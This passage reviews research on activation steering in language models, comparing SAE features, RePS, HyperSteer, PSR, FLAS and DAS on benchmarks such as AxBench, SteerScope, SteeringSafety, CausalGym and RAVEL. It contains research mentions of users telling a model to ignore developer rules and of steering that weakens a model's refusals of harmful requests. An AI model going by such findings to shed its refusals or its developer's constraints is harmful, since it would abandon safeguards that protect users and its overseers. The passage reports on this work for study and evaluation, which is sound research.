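AxBench appears to have chosen the steering factor separately for each concept. Wu and colleagues describe doing this, and Liu and colleagues, who ran the benchmark's official code, give a matching account of the selection rule. Jørgensen and Hansen therefore appear to be wrong that AxBench used one steering strength for all features. A single strength would have put SAEs at a disadvantage, because features differ in how far they can move an activation before the text breaks down. But even with a shared factor, steering strength would have varied between features, because AxBench multiplies the factor by each feature's own maximum activation.

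Jørgensen and Hansen use more data than AxBench to choose the strength. They generate 20 responses at each strength instead of ten, choose on 15, test on the other five, and repeat this over many splits, so their choice should be less noisy. But the low scores of the random features suggest that better tuning is not the main reason for the improvement.

### Sparser and more interpretable SAEs

Another possible defence of SAEs is that AxBench used the wrong ones. Jørgensen and Hansen point out that AxBench used SAEs with many active features per token because those already had labels. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 SAEs on three models, using five designs and six levels of sparsity, from about 50 to 820 active features per token. They measured interpretability with SAEBench's score and steering with AxBench's.

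Across all 90 SAEs, the rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between interpretability and steering performance is 0.298. Tau is the share of pairs that the two measures put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so, ignoring ties, the more interpretable of two SAEs also steers better in about 65% of pairs. The correlation is 0.54 for the sparsest SAEs and around zero or slightly below for those with 520 or more active features.

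Each sparsity level has only 15 SAEs, five from each model, so differences between the models could produce some of this pattern. The correlation shows only that the interpretability score is more closely related to steering performance among sparse SAEs, not that sparse SAEs steer better. Jørgensen and Hansen varied sparsity directly and found little effect on steering. AxBench's choice of SAEs is therefore probably not a major reason for its result.

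Wang and colleagues also propose a different way to select features, called Δ Token Confidence. It takes the k most probable next tokens and averages their negative log-probabilities,

C = −(1/k) Σ log pⱼ,

then measures how much C changes when they amplify a feature. Features with large changes in either direction become candidates for steering. Unlike the output score, this needs no list of expected tokens, so it measures whether a feature has a strong effect without checking that the effect matches the label.

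The sign of the change in C is hard to interpret. Wang and colleagues treat a lower C as greater confidence, but if the probabilities of the top two tokens go from 0.5 and 0.4 to 0.98 and 0.01, C rises from 0.80 to 2.31 even though the model has become more certain. This does not affect which features are selected, because the selection uses only the size of the change.

They report steering scores 52.52% higher on average than with the output score. However, they rank the features, test steering with several subsets, and keep the best subset for each SAE. Part of the gain may therefore come from picking a subset that scored highest by chance. As with the other filters, the scores also exclude the rejected features.

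Among the selected features, the correlation between interpretability and steering disappears. Wang and colleagues conclude that interpretability is irrelevant for the features that steer best. Keeping only strong features also reduces the variation in steering, which could lower the correlation by itself.

### Steering with many features

All the AxBench tests above use a single feature at a time, but an SAE may divide one concept among several features, a problem known as feature splitting. For anger, one feature might respond to mild irritation, another to rage and a third to swearing. Steering with only one of them would miss part of the concept.

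Several methods therefore use labelled examples to rank features, for instance by the difference in average activation between positive and negative examples, and combine the top k into one vector. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, show that adding more features eventually stops helping and can make steering worse. They also built 32 sets, each containing the top 50 features and 50 drawn at random from the next 100. Some of these sets beat the ordinary top 100, but a few of the 32 could do so by luck, so this is only weak evidence that the ranking is poor.

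Their method, NIFS, goes down the ranking and adds each feature with its nearest neighbours, the features whose decoder directions have the highest cosine similarity to its own. It stops when it has k features. NIFS multiplies each neighbour's contribution by its similarity to the closest top-ranked feature, so a neighbour with an activation of 4 and a similarity of 0.25 enters the vector with a weight of 1.

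A feature's neighbours are not always related to it in meaning. In a task to make text less toxic, a feature for strong anger has neighbours for profanity and other negative emotions, but one neighbour of a feature for medical test results is a feature for punctuation marks.

The study compares four rankings on two models and three tasks: resolving conflicts between the model's knowledge and a given text, changing sentiment, and reducing toxicity. NIFS improves the success rate in all 24 cases, by a median of about 1.2 percentage points. The largest gain, on toxicity with Llama 2 7B, is from 80.8% to 85.3%. The gains are more impressive for their consistency than their size, since many are smaller than the variation between repeated runs.

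The comparison with ordinary steering vectors is more relevant to the dispute over AxBench. On the same toxicity task, a difference-of-means vector computed from the raw activations reaches 67.9% and a probe 71.4%. All four SAE methods score higher than both, even without NIFS. The SAE methods also win in most other cases, but the difference-of-means vector is slightly ahead of them all on knowledge conflicts with Gemma 2 2B. SAEs can steer better than simple directions when labelled examples are used to select and weight many features. However, the main comparison leaves out prompting, and the SAE methods lose the advantage of working without labelled examples.

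### Using the SAE to clean a supervised direction

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, use the SAE to filter activations before applying other methods. They encode the activations of labelled examples, keep the k features whose average values differ most between positive and negative examples, and set the rest to zero. They then decode the result, add back the SAE's original reconstruction error, and use the cleaned activations to compute a difference-of-means or train a probe.

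A little algebra shows what this does to difference-of-means. If Δⱼ is the difference in feature j's average value between positives and negatives, dⱼ is its decoder direction and Δe is the difference in average reconstruction error, the ordinary difference-of-means is

v = Σⱼ Δⱼ dⱼ + Δe.

The cleaned version has the same form but sums over only the k features with the largest differences. It drops only the smallest terms and keeps all of Δe, which limits how much noise the filter can remove, although many small terms could still add up.

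The tests cover six behaviours, such as flattering the user or agreeing to be modified, with 50 open-ended questions each. Success is the share of questions on which the model shows the desired behaviour with steering, minus the share without it. The table gives averages over the six behaviours on Llama 3.1 8B, calculated from the published results:

| Direction | No filter | k = 1,000 | k = 2,000 | k = 5,000 | k = 10,000 |
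|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference-of-means | 19.7% | 23.3% | 21.7% | 19.0% | 23.0% |
| Linear probe | 17.3% | 13.7% | 14.0% | 16.3% | 12.3% |

Zhao and colleagues report improvements for both methods, but they compare the best of the four values of k for each behaviour with a single unfiltered result. With k fixed in advance, the filter helps difference-of-means at three of the four values and makes the probe worse at all four. Each question counts for two percentage points of a behaviour's score, so many of the differences for single behaviours amount to only one to three answers. On Gemma 2 2B, the filter raises the difference-of-means average over three behaviours from 10.7% to 16% at k = 50, but hardly changes it at the other three values.

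They also support the noise explanation by showing that amplifying the discarded features generally makes steering less successful. This shows that a lot of such noise is harmful, but not that noise at its usual level is.

Probes may detect a concept well but steer poorly because they point away from the concept to cancel noise. If so, removing the noise should improve their steering. Filtering did not improve the probe's steering here, which is slight evidence against that explanation, though the filter may have left much of the noise in place.

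## Do newer steering methods beat prompting once side effects are counted?

Several newer steering methods beat prompting on AxBench's overall score. But in SteerScope, the broadest test of side effects so far, none of these newer methods makes a model express the concept more strongly than prompting does without also doing more damage. Yang and colleagues ran 23 methods on the same data for that test. When AxBench came out, Wu and colleagues wrote that steering had "not yet exhausted its potential". Later methods have confirmed this by learning from preferences between two answers, from thousands of other concepts, or from prompting itself.

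### RePS: learning from pairs of answers

AxBench's trained steering methods are trained to raise the probability of responses that express the concept. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduced RePS (reference-free preference steering), which learns from pairs of answers to the same instruction, one with the concept and one without. Training favours the answer with the concept when steering is on, and the ordinary answer when the steering direction is removed from the activations.

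Let x be the instruction, y the ordinary answer and y_c the answer with the concept. For the first aim, training raises

Δ₊ = (β₊ / |y_c|) log p(y_c | x, steered) − (1 / |y|) log p(y | x, steered),

where |y| is the length of the answer in tokens. The weight β₊ is the gap between the two answers' log-probabilities before steering, or 1 if the gap is smaller than that. If the unsteered model gives the ordinary answer a log-probability of −60 and the answer with the concept −90, β₊ is 30. Training then concentrates on the improbable answer, such as a reply to a programming question that mentions the Golden Gate Bridge.

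The second aim has the same form with the answers swapped. To remove the direction w, RePS replaces the activation h with

h − (max(0, h · w) / ‖w‖²) w,

so if w is (2,0), the activation (5,5) becomes (0,5). The loss is −log σ(Δ₊) − log σ(Δ₋), where σ is the sigmoid function and Δ₋ is the score for the second aim.

The table compares RePS with prompting and with a single vector the same team trained on likelihood alone. The scores in the 12B and 27B columns come from Gemma 3 models tested on 100 concepts with longer responses, so they can be compared only within a column.

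| Method | 2B L10 | 2B L20 | 9B L20 | 9B L31 | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 | 1.486 | 1.547 |
| Single vector, likelihood | 0.663 | 0.568 | 0.788 | 0.580 | 1.219 | 1.228 |
| Single vector, RePS | 0.756 | 0.606 | 0.892 | 0.624 | 1.230 | 1.269 |
| LoRA, RePS | 0.798 | 0.793 | 0.631 | 0.633 | 0.950 | 0.982 |
| LoReFT, RePS | 0.758 | 0.805 | 0.757 | 0.759 | 0.651 | 0.436 |

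RePS beats prompting in five of six cases on the 2B model. On the larger models, it always scores lower than prompting, and its best version on the 27B model scores 0.278 lower.

The second row is perhaps the most surprising, because its steering vector scores 0.788 at layer 20 of the 9B model, where AxBench's supervised vector, trained with the same aim, scored only 0.024. Wu, Yu and colleagues varied the steering strength at random during training and searched widely for good training settings, with 72 runs for each combination of method and objective on the smaller models. The original vector therefore failed more because of how it was trained and scaled than because it learned from likelihood. Learning from preferences adds another 0.104 at that layer, but only 0.011 and 0.041 on the two largest models.

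### HyperSteer: writing a vector from a description

RePS still requires new examples and a new training run for every concept. HyperSteer does the training once, for all concepts. It uses a hypernetwork, which is a network whose output serves as parameters for another model. In the version that works best, Sun, Baskaran and colleagues (2025), in *HyperSteer*, produce a steering vector in four steps:

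1. The hypernetwork, a copy of the Gemma model without its later layers, reads a description of the concept.
2. At each of its layers, it also reads the steered model's activations on the user's request, through an attention mechanism.
3. A small final network turns the hypernetwork's last activation into one vector.
4. The steered model adds this vector to its activations at layer 20, at every token.

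HyperSteer's training set contains about 16,000 AxBench concepts with 72 examples each. On concepts from this set, it scores slightly higher than prompting on the leaderboard. On 500 concepts outside the training set, it scores 0.608 and 0.934, each about 0.155 below prompting. The unseen concepts are the fairer comparison because HyperSteer, like prompting, is supposed to need only a description of the concept.

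In the same experiment, HyperSteer performs worse when it uses one fixed vector per concept. A version that takes only the concept description as input, and so produces the same vector for every request, scores 0.373 and 0.633 on unseen concepts. Much of HyperSteer's performance therefore comes from fitting the vector to the request.

### PSR: copying what a prompt does

A steering prompt also changes the model's activations, because later tokens attend to it. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) measure this change by running the model over the same response with and without the steering prompt and subtracting the activations, which gives one difference vector per token. The differences are large on some tokens and close to zero on others, whereas ordinary steering adds the same vector to every token.

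Their method, prompt steering replacement (PSR), learns a strength for each token from the token's own activation:

h → h + α × max(0, h · w + b) × z.

Here z is the steering direction, w and b determine the strength at each token, and α is an overall strength that the user sets. If α is 1 and h · w + b is 4, −1 and 0.5 for three tokens, PSR moves their activations by 4z, 0 and 0.5z. S-PSR does this at one layer and A-PSR at all of them.

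Heyman and Vandeputte tried two training aims. One is the usual likelihood of the response. The other, here called imitation, minimises the squared difference between the steered activations and those that the prompt produces. Their AxBench scores at layer 20 separate the contribution of each ingredient:

| Intervention | 2B, likelihood | 2B, imitation | 9B, likelihood | 9B, imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
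| One layer, same strength everywhere | 0.504 | 0.311 | 0.633 | 0.903 |
| One layer, strength per token (S-PSR) | 0.618 | 0.367 | 0.667 | 0.900 |
| All layers, same strength everywhere | 0.792 | 0.783 | 0.757 | 1.053 |
| All layers, strength per token (A-PSR) | 0.690 | 0.871 | 0.827 | 1.120 |

A-PSR trained by imitation beats prompting on both models (0.871 against 0.731, and 1.120 against 1.075). Most of its score comes from imitating the prompt at every layer. Setting the steering strength per token, which Heyman and Vandeputte present as the main idea, adds only a further 0.088 and 0.067. It makes no difference when steering a single layer of the 9B model with imitation training.

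The first row's likelihood scores, 0.504 and 0.633, are nearly the same as ReFT-r1's 0.509 and 0.630, so the detection scores in ReFT-r1's training seem to add little to its steering, although they may still make its direction a good detector. The 0.903 for imitation comes from adding one vector at one layer. Difference-of-means steers the same way but scores 0.322, so at least on the larger model, much of the weakness of simple steering comes from the choice of vector.

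A-PSR leads prompting because its concept ratings are higher, but on the 2B model its answers are noticeably less relevant to the instruction. Two other tests gave mixed results. When Heyman and Vandeputte steered three models towards personality traits and compared methods at equal coherence, A-PSR beat prompting by about one percentage point on two models and by 12 on the third. On formatting instructions, which a program can check, prompting beat A-PSR on three of four models, including by 14 points on Gemma 2 9B.

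Combining S-PSR with prompting worked better than either alone. Adding S-PSR to the prompt raised accuracy on the formatting instructions from 85.7% to 93.1% on the 9B model, with almost no loss of coherence. On Mistral 7B, it raised accuracy from 61.8% to 85.5%, but coherence fell from 81.5 to 75.5 out of 100.

### FLAS: a path through activation space

Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Steering Vector*, replace the single push with several smaller ones. Their method, FLAS (flow-based activation steering), learns a velocity v(h, t, c), which gives a direction and speed for an activation h at time t, given a description of the concept c. It then follows the velocity for a total time T in N steps:

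hₖ₊₁ = hₖ + (T/N) × v(hₖ, kT/N, c).

With T = 2 and N = 3, a constant velocity of (3,0) moves the activation by (2,0) three times, for a total of (6,0). Ordinary steering along (3,0) with strength 2 gives the same result. If the velocity changes to (0,3) after the first step, the total move is (2,4). The velocity also differs between tokens, because a small transformer block computes it from the activation, the earlier tokens and the description.

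Like HyperSteer, FLAS trains once on about 16,000 concepts and then needs only a description of a concept to steer toward it. It has less than 1/26 as many trainable parameters as HyperSteer. Jin and colleagues vary T during training so that one setting, T = 2, works for all concepts without the tuning that AxBench does for other steering methods.

On unseen concepts, FLAS scores 1.015 on the 2B model, well above 0.762 for prompting. On the 9B model, it scores 1.113 against 1.091 for prompting. The 95% interval for the 2B score runs from 0.968 to 1.060. If the 9B score is about as uncertain, its lead of 0.022 is too small to show which method is better on that model.

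The bent path explains only part of the gain. With a single step, FLAS scores 0.837 on the 2B model, which is above prompting. Three steps raise the score to 1.015, and ten steps add almost nothing more. The number of training concepts matters at least as much. When Jin and colleagues trained FLAS on smaller sets of concepts, it overtook prompting somewhere between 1,900 and 5,500 concepts.

### How good is the evidence from AxBench?

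The table collects the main results at layer 20. Prompting needs no training on a concept, so its two pairs of scores differ only because the two sets contain different concepts.

| Method | 2B, concepts used in training | 9B, concepts used in training | 2B, new concepts | 9B, new concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 | 0.762 | 1.091 |
| RePS, single vector | 0.606 | 0.892 | – | – |
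| HyperSteer | 0.742 | 1.091 | 0.608 | 0.934 |
| A-PSR | 0.871 | 1.120 | – | – |
| FLAS | 1.025 | 1.185 | 1.015 | 1.113 |

All four papers follow AxBench's procedure, but they reuse previously published scores for prompting, at least for the concepts used in training. As the SAE comparisons showed, scores for the same method can change a good deal between runs with different instructions or a different judge. HyperSteer and A-PSR lead prompting by 0.016 and 0.045 on the 9B model, but these leads would be more convincing if the steering and prompting scores came from the same run.

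The steering methods are also trained on responses written by GPT-4o-mini, the same model that judges the results. FLAS trains on more than a million of these responses (16,000 × 72), so it may learn to work concepts into answers in a way this judge easily recognises. A prompted Gemma model doesn't get this training. Nobody has tested how much using the same model for training data and judging affects the scores.

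AxBench's score reflects only damage to fluency and instruction-following, which is a larger gap in the evidence. A steered model could give fluent, relevant answers about the Golden Gate Bridge and still be worse at arithmetic.

### Eleven side effects in one number

Yang and colleagues built SteerScope to measure such damage. They retrained the methods on AxBench's concepts with new examples, at layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B and 9B or at several layers where a method requires it. For each instruction, DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote one response with the concept and one without. This removes the differences in author and genre between positive and negative examples in AxBench's own data. Difference-of-means still steers poorly, improving the overall score on a set of 50 text concepts by 0.219 for the 2B model and 0.346 for the 9B model. These gains are only slightly larger than its AxBench scores, so those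 differences were probably not the main reason for its weakness.

Of SteerScope's 15 metrics, one is the familiar concept rating, and three concern other languages and the dependence on training data. The other eleven measure side effects:

- fluency and relevance to the instruction, which the judge rates from 0 to 2
- accuracy on tests of general knowledge, mathematics, language understanding, truthfulness and verifiable instructions
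- two measures of social bias
- the rates at which the model complies with harmful requests and refuses harmless ones

Each metric becomes a degradation,

d = (score without steering − score with steering) / range,

with the sign reversed for metrics where lower is better. The composite side effect is the average of the eleven. Suppose steering lowers relevance from 1.9 to 1.5, lowers mathematics accuracy from 40% to 34%, raises wrongful refusals from 5% to 12% and changes nothing else. The degradations are 0.2, 0.06 and 0.07, and the composite is 0.33 / 11 = 0.03. A small composite can therefore include a serious loss in one area.

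A-PSR raises the concept rating by 1.20 points on the 2B model and 1.30 on the 9B model. Its composite measure of side effects is 0.11 on the 2B model and 0.12 on the 9B, meaning that metrics worsen by an average of 11 and 12 percentage points of their range. AxBench does not measure most of this damage. On the 50 text concepts, losses in fluency and relevance could explain roughly a quarter of the composite on the 2B model and a ninth on the 9B. The rest must come from the other nine metrics, which fall by an average of about 10 points on the 2B model and 13 on the 9B.

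Yang and colleagues plot every method's concept rating against its composite side-effect score at each steering strength. Their main prompting baseline works as in AxBench, with DeepSeek writing an instruction for each concept. No activation steering method achieves a higher concept rating than this baseline at any strength without a larger composite score. Side effects generally grow with steering strength, and methods that learn from a model's outputs do less damage for a given effect than difference-of-means, PCA and SAE features. FaithSteer-BENCH cannot trace such curves because it tests each method at only one calibrated strength. According to Yang and colleagues, CLaS-Bench and SteerEval cover only some of the side effects.

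Someone who wants the concept to be as prominent as possible may still accept the damage A-PSR does. On the 50 text concepts, A-PSR also beats prompting on AxBench's overall score, with an improvement of 1.18 against 1.03 on the 9B model. But SteerScope includes a simpler method, a fixed instruction telling the model to work the concept in even if it makes no sense. On the 9B model, this instruction raises the concept rating by 1.45, slightly more than A-PSR's 1.41, though the resulting answers are considerably less relevant.

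However, SteerScope is a poor test of HyperSteer and FLAS because it trains them on 500 concepts, compared with 16,000 in their own papers. On the 2B model, FLAS improves the overall score by 0.62 and prompting improves it by 0.84, whereas Jin and colleagues report that FLAS beats prompting. It is unknown how a fully trained FLAS would do on the eleven side effects.

Prompting may owe some of its advantage to the format of the tests. On multiple-choice questions, SteerScope uses the model's probabilities for the possible answers and doesn't have it write a response. A prompted model can use the context to mostly ignore an instruction to mention bridges when choosing between A and B, whereas a steering vector changes the activation whatever the question. This would be a real advantage over steering that is left on all the time, but a user who could switch steering off for such questions would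 avoid much of the damage.

### Do the equal weights decide the result?

The composite gives all eleven metrics equal weight. Social bias and responses to harmful or suspicious requests supply two metrics each, so each topic makes up 2/11 of the composite, while mathematics makes up 1/11. Dividing by the range also treats a ten-point loss of accuracy as equally bad on every test. A model that scores low before steering has little room to get worse, and Yang and colleagues suspect that the 2B model starts so low on some tests that further damage hardly shows.

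To check the weighting, they drew a million random sets of weights and recalculated the composite with each set. They then counted how often any other method, at any strength, had both a higher concept rating and a lower composite than the prompting baseline.

| Weights | Prompting unbeaten, 2B | Prompting unbeaten, 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Close to equal | 100.00% | 100.00% |
| Any weights equally likely | 99.83% | 99.92% |
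| Concentrated on a few metrics | 88.61% | 92.07% |

Prompting's unbeaten result therefore doesn't depend on equal weighting, though with concentrated weights another method does better in about one in nine draws on the 2B model. For a user who cares mainly about one thing, such as mathematics, that metric matters most, because some steering methods do less damage than prompting on individual tests. At low strengths, steering improves a few scores. Some vectors raise the 2B model's accuracy on general knowledge, and the gain disappears or becomes a loss when Yang and colleagues reverse the direction.

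Being unbeaten in this sense is a fairly weak property, because even a method that barely changed the text would have it if no stronger method did less harm. The check varies only the weights, so it cannot show how the results would change if the list included other side effects, or how much the measurements would vary if repeated.

### Steering in other languages

Steering that works in English may fail when the user writes in another language. Yang and colleagues trained on English examples, then tested the models on matched instructions in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. Retention is the average improvement in AxBench's overall score in these four languages divided by the improvement in English, so 1 means the whole effect carries over. The concept gains in the table are for English.

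| Method | 2B, concept gain | 2B, retention | 9B, concept gain | 9B, retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.08 | 0.95 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.92 | 1.41 | 0.96 |
| RePS | 0.92 | 0.57 | 1.39 | 0.76 |
| HyperSteer | 0.79 | 0.57 | 1.25 | 0.76 |
| Difference-of-means | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| FLAS | 1.06 | 0.43 | 1.15 | 0.70 |

On the 2B model, prompting keeps its whole effect in languages other than English and A-PSR keeps 92% of its own, while difference-of-means and FLAS lose more than half of theirs. Difference-of-means has the same small effect on the concept rating as in English (0.31), but its losses in relevance and fluency more than double. For FLAS, the concept gain itself falls from 1.06 to 0.47. Its 500 training concepts may have been too little variety for it to handle a change of language.

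A method can have high retention even when it improves the score only slightly. On the 9B model, the linear probe has the highest retention, 1.23, because its small improvement of 0.21 in English rises to 0.26 in other languages. In those languages, as in English, A-PSR improves the overall score most, by 1.13 on the 9B model compared with 0.98 for prompting. On the 2B model, its lead shrinks to 0.02. Prompting therefore has an advantage in SteerScope because of the wider set of side effects, not the change of language.

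### When the user overrides the prompt

The composite score does not account for one weakness of prompting. A user can tell the model to ignore an earlier instruction, but cannot remove a steering vector with a message.

Wu, Yu and colleagues tested this with steering that suppresses a concept. They used AxBench's formula but reversed the concept rating, so that 2 means the concept is absent. In ordinary use, prompting suppressed concepts better than RePS on every model, scoring 1.258 against 1.031 on the 27B model. They then took 20 rules a developer might set and had the user ask the model to break them. On the 27B model, RePS scored 0.734, while prompting scored 0.275 with the developer's instruction before the user's request and 0.135 with it after.

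Prompting did worse on the larger models, perhaps because they follow the user's instructions more faithfully as well as the developer's. On the 9B model, RePS scored 0.952 when steering at layer 20 but only 0.518 at layer 31, slightly below the better of the two prompts (0.561). Steering can therefore be safer than prompting when users have a reason to get around the developer's wishes, provided it is applied at a suitable layer.

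### Drift between safety behaviours

The concepts in AxBench and SteerScope are mostly topics. When the aim of steering is itself a safety property, side effects on other safety properties matter more. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *SteeringSafety*, measure them on 18 datasets and three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They group the datasets into nine perspectives:

- refusal of harmful requests
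- implicit bias and explicit bias, as two separate perspectives
- hallucinations that contradict the given text, and hallucinations that add unsupported claims
- social behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring a brand
- reasoning
- epistemic integrity, which covers common misconceptions and subtle changes to a user's stated opinion
- normative judgement, which covers everyday morality and political views

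They steer on the first five and measure what happens to all the others. Effectiveness is the share of the possible improvement that steering achieves, averaged over the target's datasets:

effectiveness = average of (y_steered − y) / (1 − y).

A rise from 0.8 to 0.9 counts as 0.5, because it closes half the distance to a perfect score. Entanglement is the typical size of the changes elsewhere:

entanglement = √(average of (y_steered − y)²).

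If four other datasets change by 0.1, −0.3, 0 and 0, entanglement is √(0.10 / 4) = 0.16. Dividing effectiveness by entanglement gives about 3.2 in this example. This ratio can be misleading, since steering that closed only 2% of the distance with an entanglement of 0.005 would score higher, at 4.

Entanglement squares each change, so improvements and losses count alike. This is reasonable for political views, where no direction of change is an improvement, but it also penalizes a method that accidentally improves the model's reasoning. SteerScope's composite instead lets a gain on one metric cancel a loss on another, so a method could have high entanglement and a composite near zero.

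All the methods that Siu and colleagues tested cause substantial changes outside their target. Social behaviours are the most vulnerable and get worse by up to 76%. Steering that weakens refusals is the most effective of the five interventions, but it often makes moral judgements worse. Steering against hallucinations shifts political views 25% to the right on one model and 28% to the left on another, so a developer who finds tolerable side effects on one model can't assume they will be the same on the next.

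Difference-of-means does much better on SteeringSafety than on AxBench. Two methods that use it are consistently the strongest on refusal and bias, while no method is clearly best on hallucinations. These two methods remove the direction from the activations, or shift the activations to a typical value along it, rather than pushing the model towards a new topic. Refusal is also a yes-or-no concept, which suits a single direction. The low rank of difference-of-means on AxBench therefore depends partly on the task, which is to work arbitrary topics into unrelated answers. SteeringSafety has no prompting baseline, so it doesn't test whether a prompt would cause less drift.

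Siu and colleagues include two ways to limit side effects. In the standard setting, they discard any combination of layer and strength that changes the model's next-token probabilities too much on ordinary instructions. Their main results come from combinations that passed this filter, which suggests that limiting changes on ordinary requests does little to guarantee stable behaviour on safety tests.

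The other way is conditional steering, which compares the model's activation with a stored pattern and steers only if the two are similar enough. A question about physics can then pass through unchanged, while a request of the targeted kind triggers the intervention. How well this limits side effects depends on how reliably the condition detects the right requests, and simple directions are far better at detection than at steering.

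## Which method wins when the right internal variable is known?

Distributed alignment search (DAS) usually wins, although it trains on the same kind of test that determines its score. AxBench and the later steering suites measure whether a concept appears in the text. Another group of suites starts from a hypothesis about how a model works out an answer, such as that it adds two numbers by computing a carry. A method must find the part of the activation that holds the carry, and it succeeds if changing that part changes the answer as the hypothesis predicts.

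### Copying part of an activation

Researchers call this test an interchange intervention. Mueller and colleagues illustrate it in MIB with the sum 17 + 25:

1. The model reads "17+25=", which it would normally complete with 42.
2. In a separate run, the model reads "30+47=", and the researcher saves its activation at the same layer and position.
3. The researcher copies the candidate part of that activation, and nothing else, into the first run.
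4. The first run continues to its answer.

Adding 7 and 5 carries a one, but adding 0 and 7 does not, so the model should answer 32 if the copied part holds only the carry. An answer of 42 would mean the part has no effect, and 77 would suggest it holds the whole second sum. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of prompt pairs that give the predicted answer.

If the candidate part is a direction a of length one, the swap changes the first run's activation h to

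h + (h′ · a − h · a) a,

where h′ is the activation from the second run. Suppose a is (0.6,0.8), h is (2,5) and h′ is (6,1). The scores along a are 5.2 for h and 4.4 for h′, so the swap adds −0.8 times a and gives (1.52,4.36). The new activation has the second run's score along a and is otherwise the same as before. Unlike steering, the swap needs no strength setting, because the second run determines how far the activation moves.

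### Training a direction for the swap

Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced DAS in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023). In its simplest form, DAS starts from a random direction and performs the swap on many pairs of training prompts. Training then adjusts the direction to minimise

−log p(predicted answer | first prompt, with the swap),

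while the model's own weights stay fixed. A probe learns from what a prompt contains, whereas DAS learns from what the model answers after the edit.

When a variable needs more than one dimension, DAS learns a rotation of the activation space and swaps the first k coordinates of the rotated activation. The user normally has to choose k, but a variant called Boundless DAS learns it during training, as *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) explains. Another variant, HyperDAS, uses a hypernetwork to find where in the model to make the swap, so the user doesn't have to try many layers and tokens.

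### CausalGym: grammatical contrasts

CausalGym (February 2024) compares seven ways of finding a direction on 29 tasks in English grammar. Arora and colleagues adapted 28 of them from SyntaxGym, an older collection of syntax tests. One task uses the prompts "The author near the senators", which should be followed by "is", and "The authors near the senators", which should be followed by "are". If a method has found the direction for grammatical number, replacing the first prompt's value along that direction with the second's should make the model prefer "are" after the first prompt.

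The score is the natural logarithm of the factor by which the swap changes the odds between the two words. If the probabilities of "is" and "are" go from 0.6 and 0.1 to 0.1 and 0.4, the odds fall from 6 to 1/4, a factor of 24, and the score is about 3.2. Arora and colleagues train each method on 400 examples per task and test it on another 100. At each layer they take the score from the token position where the method works best, then average these scores over layers.

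Because DAS trains on the model's output, it might learn to force an answer instead of finding a variable the model uses. Arora and colleagues therefore added a control task that replaces the correct words with "dog" and "give", which no grammatical rule links to singular and plural subjects. A method's selectivity is its effect on the real task minus its effect on the control.

The table gives averages over all tasks for two of the nine Pythia models in the study. Pythia is a family of language models of different sizes trained on the same data.

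| Method | Effect, 70M | Effect, 6.9B | Selectivity, 70M | Selectivity, 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 7.60 | 9.95 | 2.87 | 2.48 |
| Linear probe | 2.70 | 3.42 | 2.86 | 3.79 |
| Difference-of-means | 2.12 | 2.91 | 2.15 | 2.85 |
| k-means | 1.20 | 1.87 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| PCA | 1.16 | 1.81 | 1.05 | 1.50 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.11 | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.34 |
| Random direction | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

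DAS has by far the largest effect on every model. On the 6.9B model, it changes the odds by a factor of about 21,000 (if the logarithms are natural), compared with about 30 for the probe. But subtracting the control removes about three quarters of DAS's effect. The probe is more selective than DAS on every model from 160M parameters upwards, and difference-of-means is more selective than DAS from 1.4B upwards.

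Replacing "is" and "are" with "dog" and "give" in the control doesn't change the directions found by the probe and difference-of-means, because these methods learn only which prompts are singular and which are plural. DAS must be retrained for the control and finds a different direction. Selectivity may therefore be too harsh on DAS, because being able to force "dog" in the control does not prove that it forces "is" in the real task. However, DAS also found an effect in the 1B model before any training, when the model could not yet have learned a rule of grammar.

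Two of the weaker results in CausalGym bear on why good detectors can steer badly. Linear discriminant analysis, the noise-cancelling detector from the discussion of AxBench, has less than a tenth of the effect of difference-of-means on the larger model. This fits that discussion's geometric explanation, although 400 examples may be too few to estimate well how the entries vary together. The linear probe, however, beats difference-of-means on every model, although it steers much worse than difference-of-means on AxBench. CausalGym's paired prompts differ in only one grammatical feature, so a probe has less unrelated variation to cancel. Arora and colleagues also report the better of two probe settings for the larger models.

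The choice of method matters less for finding where a model stores a variable. Arora and colleagues trace how the 1B model uses a negative subject to predict "any" after "No athlete that loved the ministers has landed". DAS and probing largely agree on which positions are important. The information moves first to "that", then to "has" in the middle layers, and finally to "landed".

### RAVEL: changing one fact about a city

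A swap can produce the right answer and still change other facts that it should leave alone. RAVEL, also from February 2024, tests for this with entities that have several attributes, such as cities with a continent, a language and a time zone. In Huang and colleagues' example, copying the continent part from a run on "Tokyo is a large city" into a run on "Paris is in the continent of" should make the model answer "Asia". The same swap on "People in Paris speak" should leave the answer as "French".

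The cause score is the share of swaps that change the target attribute as predicted, and the isolation score is the share that leave the other attributes unchanged. RAVEL averages the two. The table shows results on Llama 2 7B, in per cent, for entities and for prompt wordings that the methods did not see in training.

| Method | New entities | New wordings |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-task DAS | 60.1 | 65.6 |
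| DAS | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| Multi-task mask over neurons | 53.7 | 53.9 |
| Mask over neurons | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| Linear adversarial probe | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| SAE features | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Whole activation | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| PCA | 39.5 | 39.1 |

These scores are less impressive than they look, because leaving the activation unchanged would score about 50. Its cause score would be 0 and its isolation score close to the maximum, since Huang and colleagues generally test only prompts that the model answers correctly. Compared with no intervention, the SAE does slightly worse and ordinary DAS only a little better.

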